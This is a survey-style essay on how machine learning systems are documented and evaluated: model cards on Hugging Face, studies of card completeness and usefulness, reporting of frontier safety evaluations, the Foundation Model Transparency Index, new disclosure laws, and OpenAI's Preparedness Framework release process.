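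*ProdPilot* (2026) is for software that people produce largely by instructing an AI model. It learns from 684 real deployments which practices predict whether a project can be deployed, and uses its estimate of whether a project can be deployed as one condition of an automated gate. This is better than asking experts what ought to matter, but successful deployment is a low standard, and the shop's model in the earlier example would have met it.

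### Tests that come with the tools

Breck and colleagues thought shared software could spread the tests that individual teams found too hard. They scored an imaginary system built with TFX, Google's platform for machine learning pipelines, and found that following the platform's standard recommendations was enough to rate it "reasonably tested". They had not yet scored any real systems that used TFX.

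Google later released part of this software publicly. In September 2018, Mewald and Polyzotis's *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* announced a free library for checking and monitoring data too large to inspect by hand. According to a later paper, *TensorFlow Data Validation*, hundreds of product teams at Google use it. Amazon developed a similar library, Deequ. According to *Deequ: Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, the library examines a dataset and suggests rules for it, so engineers don't have to write them all from scratch.

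It is hard to say how much of this the rubric caused, because TFX already existed when Google published the 2017 version, and the rubric and the tools both grew out of Google's experience. The link is clearer for Giskard, which makes testing software for AI. Combessie (2021), in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, names the rubric as one of Giskard's inspirations.

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google, which trained more than 450,000 models over four months. The pipeline it presents as typical includes components that validate the data and the model, and the data check can stop the later steps if it finds errors. This suggests that these built-in checks were a normal part of TFX pipelines, but it doesn't show how many teams used them.

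In the same records, only one retrained model in four went live. This figure doesn't measure how many bad models the checks caught. A model may also have been held back because it was no better than the current one, or because the platform was limiting updates to avoid an overload.

Outside Google, adoption seems to have been patchy. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, published by Amazon, concludes that many industrial systems don't make full use of data validation, and names a lack of automation as one of the main reasons. Booking.com responded to its own gap in monitoring by building one platform for the whole company, which Castelli and colleagues expected to close the gap for every system without extra work by the teams. Every system would then satisfy the monitoring item, but an alert is only useful if someone responds to it, and some teams had not known which systems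 they owned.

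## Do model cards get filled in, and does anyone use them?

Google's rubric helps a team check its own system, but people who download another team's model usually can't inspect that team's tests and have to rely on what it publishes. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a model card of one or two pages with it. They were responding to failures discovered only after products were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

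The proposed card has nine sections, which authors can adapt to their model.

| Section | What it should tell the reader |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and whom to contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions for which performance may vary |
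| Metrics | How the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets they tested the model on, and why |
| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, or at least how groups are represented if the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken to reduce them |
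| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for policymakers, developers comparing models, engineers building a model into a product, and organisations deciding whether to adopt one. People affected by a model's predictions might also use its card to seek a remedy. The people writing the cards were meant to benefit too, because working through the ethical questions would be worthwhile even without a precise solution.

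### How an average can hide a failure

The most demanding part of the proposal is the breakdown of results by group. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photos and it gets 34 wrong. The overall error rate of 3.4% looks low, but these invented figures show how the errors are distributed across groups.

| Group | Photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 9 | 2% |
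| Younger men | 350 | 7 | 2% |
| Older women | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Older men | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

Splitting the results by sex alone gives an error rate of 5.5% for men, and splitting them by age alone gives 9% for older people. The detector's failure on nearly a third of older men is visible only when the results are split by both. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for confidence intervals, since combined groups can be very small. With 50 photos of older men, their true error rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%.

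Mitchell and colleagues' own example card, for an actual smile detector, had a similar pattern. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often than for any other group. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole than among women. They concluded that the detector might suit an app that looks for fun moments in photos, but perhaps not one for a diverse audience.

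"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives as its second example a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version performed much more evenly, so a card for the first would have misled users of the second. The paper recommends updating the card with every release. It also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and suggests outside audits as a further check.

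### What Hugging Face changed

Most research on model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models and where Mitchell later worked. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's card as a text file with a header of metadata (labelled facts, such as the licence, that software can read). In 2022, Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* introduced an updated template, an annotated copy explaining how to fill it in, and a tool for writing cards without programming.

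The common format made cards much easier to study. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used Hugging Face's software to find and download 32,111 of them. The format also let other programs write part of a card. Of the 639 cards with information on environmental impact, 542 apparently got it from tools that train a model and insert an estimate of the carbon emissions. Without these tools, only about 3 cards in 1,000 would have included this information.

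The text below the header remained almost entirely free-form. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them. A program comparing thousands of models may fail to match "Usage" with "How to use", even though a person can guess that they mean the same thing.

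Hugging Face also calls every model's README file, a software project's usual introductory page, its "Model Card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, point out that the site doesn't check the file's content or structure when someone publishes a model. A page with one line of installation instructions therefore gets the same label as a full report.

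### Which sections do people fill in?

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card. Liang and colleagues give the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match their counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because organisations with popular models may document them better.

The average card had 191 words, and most cards left out whole subjects.

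| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues searched for keywords in the headings and the text, so these figures include cards that mentioned a subject only briefly. The contents of the sections often differed from the 2018 proposal. Evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that might expose a failure like the one in the smile detector. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable applications. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production.

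The share of new cards that discussed limitations fell by about 0.28 percentage points a week. Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing reluctance to address a model's weaknesses. But the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and hobbyists or automatic tools may have produced a larger share of the later cards. That could lower the rate even if no individual developer became more reluctant.

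A second count from the same year gave a slightly lower figure. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found documentation for 21,902 of the 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022, or 39.62%. This count excluded empty cards and was made three months before the other count, when the site was a quarter smaller. If 52% of the models added in those three months had cards, the later date could account for the whole gap. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the date and how much from the treatment of empty cards.

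The two studies differ much more on what the cards contained. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted 378 cards by hand and matched their sections to the original proposal. One card (0.3%) had a heading on ethical considerations, and one had a heading on caveats and recommendations. In the keyword search, a paragraph on bias could count as a limitation even if the card's author had given it a heading that matched neither category. One model without an ethics section generated tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

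Sorting the cards by hand also revealed empty sections. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but in 31% of all cards that heading had nothing under it. More than half of the intended-use headings were therefore empty, as were more than half of the training-data headings. Many of the headings may have come from a template.

Hugging Face's dataset cards suggest that enforcing a full template for model cards wouldn't get every section filled in. According to Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, the site enforces its template for dataset cards, and none of the 321 they sampled lacked a main section, but many authors left sections blank. They filled in 68% of the descriptions of the data but only 9% of the sections on considerations for using the data, such as biases and known limitations.

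### Did adopting the format make documentation better?

Bhat and colleagues compared documentation for four groups of models: 50 popular models on Hugging Face, 24 models on GitHub whose developers had chosen to write model cards, 30 GitHub models whose pages didn't mention model cards, and 28 models from companies. They looked for 22 kinds of information in each document.

Companies and developers who had chosen the format generally covered more subjects. Hugging Face's pages contained about as much as the GitHub pages that never mentioned model cards, and only one of its 50 discussed ethics or bias. Bhat and colleagues concluded that labelling README files as model cards hadn't encouraged people to follow the proposal.

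The comparison is imperfect because the 30 pages came from another site and covered only three types of task, and because developers who volunteer to write model cards are probably more careful than most. Still, if the label had a large effect, Hugging Face's pages should have done better than pages without it.

Across all 132 documents, 32% named situations in which people should not use the model and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% supported the discussion with measurements. These figures are generous because the researchers recorded only whether the information was present. They counted "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" as a description of the inputs a model could handle, although it doesn't specify whether the model works on news, reviews or slang. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images is far more useful because it states that the model may fail on objects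 smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dim light.

### Popular models in 2025 and 2026

Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt, and "open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained parameters. All but two had a model card. This doesn't show progress since 2022, because the most popular models were already much more likely than others to have a card in 2022.

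A keyword search found safety-related content for three quarters of the models (376). The amount depended largely on the developer. Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Alibaba used few for its Qwen models, which made up about a fifth of the sample. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. So developers apparently follow their own organisation's habits, and having millions of users puts little pressure on them to write more about safety.

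This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found longer and fuller cards among the most downloaded models. But they compared the top 100 with every card on the site, including those for models hardly anyone used. Chae and colleagues compared popular models with even more popular ones, so their results could not show a difference between popular and obscure models.

Counting keywords also can't distinguish a test result from a vague warning. Chae and colleagues found many statements such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested for it or when the safeguards failed. Some cards omitted rules that the developer had published elsewhere. For example, Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it.

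Mamirov and colleagues found better coverage of technical information. More than 90% of their 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias or fairness, often superficially. The figure for evaluation metrics is hard to compare with the 15.4% of cards that had an evaluation section in 2022, because the later sample was much smaller and the two teams chose and classified their cards differently.

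A second analysis scored the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones. A program searched the web for each required item, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. A few large developers scored around 80%, but most of the others scored below 60%.

The scoring weighted safety most heavily. Information about deceptive behaviour was worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 for all 50, and the models lost 148. They lost 124 out of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 out of 200 on child safety. Some of these losses may be unfair, because the 50 included vision models, and a test for false statements makes little sense for a program that only sorts images. A high score means only that the information exists somewhere online. It may not be on the card, and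 it may not be true.

Part of the problem is that the template is old. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original proposal came before today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers of frontier models now report these mainly in much longer system cards.

### Do better cards attract more users?

Liang and colleagues tested whether a good card affects how often people download a model. They selected 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded them in two batches, in consecutive weeks of November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The control group was 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

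| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

Downloads improved significantly for the second batch compared with the control group, but did not improve at all for the first. Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have depressed downloads after the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through it too.

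The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the increase. The researchers don't say that they chose at random which models received a card. They describe the result as a moderate correlation and call for larger randomised studies. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), no longer mentions the experiment.

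Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works, because a good card can raise or lower them. Installation instructions may attract users, while a warning to hospitals not to use the model for diagnosis should deter some. To find out whether cards prevent unsuitable uses, researchers would have to track how people used the models they downloaded and which models they decided against.

### Does writing a card make developers think?

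Some of the benefit of a model card could come from filling it in, before anyone reads it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) cites a study of this question by Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, which is a qualitative exploration according to its subtitle.

Bhat and colleagues ran a small experiment with a comparison group to measure the effect of prompts. They suspected that developers treat documentation as an afterthought, so they built a tool called DocML that shows the card's sections beside the code as a developer works. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples, and warns users about empty sections when they export the card. An earlier Google tool, the Model Card Toolkit, can insert performance statistics automatically, but the researchers found only one public GitHub project that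 had used it to make a card. They think the toolkit offers little help with the parts people have to write themselves.

Sixteen people with experience building models took part, randomly divided into two groups of eight. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand, but only one group had DocML. Participants received a card with missing sections and three statements that contradicted the code. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

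Three people with DocML added something about ethics, and nobody in the other group did. Two of them noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third discussed how it might affect two particular groups of people. But a technical fault kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task, so the tool may account for only two of the additions. Even without that problem, chance could explain the result. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

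The DocML tool didn't help participants correct the model card's existing errors. Those with the tool fixed 9 of a possible 24 contradictions, and those without it fixed 10. Most of the DocML group found it easier to move between the card and the relevant code, which might improve accuracy over a longer project.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their lab experiment was a poor test of reminders, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. A prompt might matter more to a developer who has forgotten about model cards, or less to one who sees it every day and learns to ignore it. The experiment also compared what people wrote, so it can't show whether someone who notices that a model uses race will remove that information or test for unfair results.

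### Can readers understand the cards?

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people who were exploring different kinds of model card. Ten were experts in machine learning, language processing or ethics, and the others were analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in the field. The cards described a model that classifies text as positive or negative.

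Even some of the experts found the standard format difficult. One said that cards "look a lot more like a summary of an academic paper" than a general explanation. Others worried that lay readers would struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall", and wouldn't know which questions to ask. "Tell me what to look at," one suggested. Four of the ten experts had not encountered model cards before, although all had used some kind of model documentation.

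The example also showed that deciding what belongs on a card can be hard. The model was a smaller copy of a general language model, trained further for this task, so choices made at any of these stages could have affected its behaviour. Crisan and colleagues combined text from two existing cards because neither covered the model's full history.

They then designed an interactive card that let readers try their own sentences, upload their own data and see how the model performed on particular groups. This makes readers less dependent on the developer. An analyst who works with customer complaints, for instance, could paste in real ones and see which the model gets wrong, even if the developer never tested it on complaints.

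From interviews with both groups, Crisan and colleagues concluded that interactivity, plain language and visible warnings could help non-experts make sense of a model. They hoped these features would encourage what they call productive scepticism, in which people question a model enough to judge when to trust it. But the participants were giving their impressions of a card in an interview, not deciding whether to use a model under a deadline with no alternative at hand.

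## Do frontier developers publish the safety evaluations they promise?

Most leading developers publish safety evaluations, in far more detail than an ordinary model card. However, some reports have come out weeks after the model, and even the fuller ones leave out information that readers need to judge the results.

### From model card to system card

The original one- or two-page model card suited a model with a single task, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed task. Its behaviour in a product also depends on the filters, instructions and tools around it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages that covered the model and the safeguards around it, and described tests by more than 50 outside experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Companies use the names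 loosely, and Google still calls some of its reports model cards.

### What a reader needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting one type of safety evaluation, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions about chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body instead of publishing it, and include a statement from that body in the report.

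Several of the criteria concern basic facts needed to interpret a score, such as which version of the model was tested. Developers may test versions with and without safeguards. A version that refuses dangerous questions will score badly even if it could answer them, so its score doesn't show what an attacker could learn by getting around the safeguards.

Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers can reword a question, give the model tools or let it try repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem in 20% of independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but they would give readers very different impressions of the danger.

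A report should also give a baseline for each score, such as how well human experts do on the same questions, and state what result would have led the developer to treat the model as dangerous. Otherwise the developer can decide that a score is acceptable after seeing it. The report should state the uncertainty too. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points.

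In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from 2025 against STREAM: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evaluations in the o3 report included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

| What a reader needs | What the o3 report gave for the virology test |
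|---|---|
| Model version | Results for o3 and an earlier model, o1 |
| Elicitation | The answer format, but no full account of the procedure |
| Baseline | Human scores |
| Pass mark | No statement of which results would have changed the conclusion |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval |

OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on SecureBio's virology test, using a format in which the model chooses one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format may have been unable to show the improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but OpenAI didn't explain in its report how the choice of format might affect the result.

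The Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores for any of its six chemistry and biology tests, and it compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared the model's results with published expert scores and found that it beat the experts on three tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

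Several of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, which is apparently why Reed and colleagues count 23. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23, but no single evaluation met nearly that many. The best evaluation in the Claude report fully or partly met 11 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have disproved its conclusions.

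These counts involve judgement, and STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill, because one company had already published what another left out.

### What the developers promised

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the number of signatories later grew to 16. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, many of them the same, agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. Some developers also made promises of their own, and McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

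| Promise | What the company would publish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | A report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations | Which models are significant, and when the report is due |
| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025, and information on how the company carries it out | How much detail to give, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets |
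| OpenAI, 2025 | The scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model | What other information was decisive |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Key information about how it evaluated and released its models | What counts as key, and what is too sensitive to publish |

None of these promises requires a company to report the elicitation method, baseline or uncertainty for every evaluation. A company can therefore keep its promise and still publish a report that is of little use to someone who wants to check the results.

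### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April, it told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model for free. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, with little information about dangerous capabilities. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June, 94 days after the launch.

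That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was "not a frontier model". A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it published some of its safety results on a new web page.

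In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on o3 and Claude 4 on the day they released the models.

It is debatable whether these companies broke their promises. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" meant 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If the frontier moves as models improve, OpenAI could reasonably argue that GPT-4.1 wasn't covered, because the more capable o3 came out two days later. Google's explanation is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world when it came out, and anyone could use it,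 so labeling it experimental didn't reduce the risk to the public. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking them.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks a broader range of company disclosures, including safety evaluations, training data, computing, energy use and business customers. Its researchers, many of them at Stanford University, give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the project as a way to encourage disclosure and track it over time.

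According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index team searched for public information itself in 2023, then asked companies to submit reports in 2024. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, so the team compiled reports for the other six with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion, then let the companies respond. Corrections and new disclosures at that stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

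| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, searches for 6 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found improvement in all three of its areas: the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Much of the rise came from the new method, which let companies include previously unpublished information in their reports for the index. On average, they did so for 16.6 of the 100 items. The index thus led companies to disclose more, but the rise doesn't show that they became more open in their ordinary reports.

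The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 items were the same as before, 55 were new, and the researchers had rewritten or combined the others, often making them stricter. The companies had changed too. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. Meta submitted one both times and still lost 29 points, but we can't tell how much of Meta's loss came from the stricter standard.

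Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of the three.

The total score is a poor guide to safety reporting. In 2025, five items covered the risks a company considered and how it tested for them, and another five covered the measures it built into the model to reduce those risks.

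| Company | Total score | Risk items met | Mitigation items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 80% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored twice as high as OpenAI overall but lower on both safety measures. It gained many of its points by disclosing computing and usage data that OpenAI kept private.

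Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the standard for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release. Companies have a commercial reason to publish good capability scores, whereas evidence of danger could be used against them in court. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation.

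Seven companies disclosed the risk levels at which they would take action, such as withholding a model. Mistral and xAI did not, according to Wan and colleagues, although both had promised in Seoul to set such thresholds.

Disclosure has improved on a White House commitment to protect models' trained parameters from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 11 of the 16 signatories had, by the end of 2024, published nothing about how they did this. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so these figures don't measure how much disclosure improved.

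### Proposals for a common format

STREAM helps experts judge a detailed report on one kind of risk. *EvalCards* proposes a short summary of all of a model's evaluations, so readers don't have to piece them together from papers, blogs and web pages. The summary would list the benchmark, scoring method and prompting method for each result, as well as any outside risk assessment. The proposal would also require a clear way to challenge a claim and a named team to respond.

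The researchers based the format on a review of 68 papers and tried to fill it in for three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they found no specific safety evaluations. Google's blog post on Gemini Flash 2.0 described a review by an internal safety committee but gave no findings. The documentation for OLMo 2, an openly released research model, gave only an average score of 80.6 across six safety datasets. Five scores of 95 and one of about 9 would produce the same average as six scores of about 80.

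Filling in such forms by hand takes time, which may be one reason developers haven't widely adopted earlier formats. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles a record automatically from public databases. It covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and flags missing information and disagreements between sources.

For ordinary benchmarks, the system checks whether a result comes with two settings, the model's maximum output length and its "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are. For tests in which a model carries out a series of actions, it also checks for the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method.

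Developers reported fewer of the basic settings for their tests than independent evaluators did. In 180 cases where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records included none of these settings, while the independent evaluators' records included 16.6% of them on average.

Conflicting results can be impossible to explain when details are missing. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same mathematics benchmark.

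These figures mostly describe tests of general ability, so they don't measure how complete safety reports are. They also depend on what contributors and software copied into the databases, which may omit a setting that a developer stated in a long report.

Reuel and colleagues warn that their format could encourage "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete report as evidence of a sound evaluation. A developer could test a model with a quiz on textbook facts about viruses and accurately report the version, elicitation method, expert scores, pass mark and margin of error. The report would do well on any of these checklists, but the quiz can't show whether the model could help a novice do the laboratory work. Reuel and colleagues don't give reports grades or pass marks because they want to discourage this misreading, though they admit they can't prevent it. McCaslin and colleagues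 likewise say that STREAM assesses the reporting and not the evaluation.

A complete report is useful even when the evaluation is bad. A reader who sees an example question from a quiz can object that the quiz tests the wrong thing, while a reader who sees only the quiz's name and a score has to trust the developer.

### From promises to legal duties

Parts of these promises became law in California on 1 January 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results,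 and the role of outside evaluators. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 would probably rule out a delay like Google's, since it applies whenever a developer makes a model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 would need a report is less clear, because that depends on how much computing power was used to train it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed this figure for the models in the 2025 index, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers. The law also requires summaries, which can omit much of what STREAM recommends reporting.

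New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar publication duties on large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models send a full safety report to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators may therefore see much better reports than the public does.

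Wan and colleagues believe that the code appeared too late to affect how much companies disclosed in the 2025 index. They did find a sign that it influenced what companies disclosed, as Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the code also names, to its safety framework. Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 45.0 on average, compared with 33.8 for those that hadn't, but this is weak evidence that signing made them more open. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to about 38, and the gap shrinks from 11.2 points to about 4. Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the index, also helped write the code.

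There is little evidence yet on whether reporting has improved since these laws took effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier models rarely come with results on responsible-AI benchmarks, but its finding that openness declined in 2025 relies on an edition of the Transparency Index finished before SB 53 applied. The records Reuel and colleagues collected in 2026 include many older results, so they can't show a change either. Researchers could get a much better answer by applying STREAM to the 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and comparing them with the three that Reed and colleagues assessed.

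## Have pre-deployment evaluations changed release decisions?

Test results have led developers to add safeguards to a model, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. In other cases, a company released a model despite its testers' doubts, or outsiders accused it of ignoring its own rules. Most of the evidence about how companies made these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

### From a test result to a decision

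OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows in detail how a frontier safety framework is supposed to work. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research.

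Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

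Staff first run automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people keep finding ways to draw more capability from a model after its release. If the automated tests leave doubts, staff can commission "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

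The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members and chair are appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or their designee makes the decision.

| Step | What happens | Gate or advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Staff test every covered model and report the scores | Compulsory, but a high score doesn't stop a release by itself |
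| Deep dive | The advisory group can request more evidence | Optional |
| Capability finding | The group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical | Advice that determines which safeguards apply |
| Safeguards at High | The model needs adequate safeguards before release | Gate on release |
| Safeguards at Critical | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Gate on development and release |
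| Recommendation | The group recommends release, more checks or stronger safeguards | Advice |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a designated person decides, and may accept remaining risks | Opens or closes the gates |
| Board oversight | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | The board can stop a release, but its approval isn't required |

The two gates depend on judgement. A High model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. It describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative. The chief executive can also decide without the advisory group's participation.

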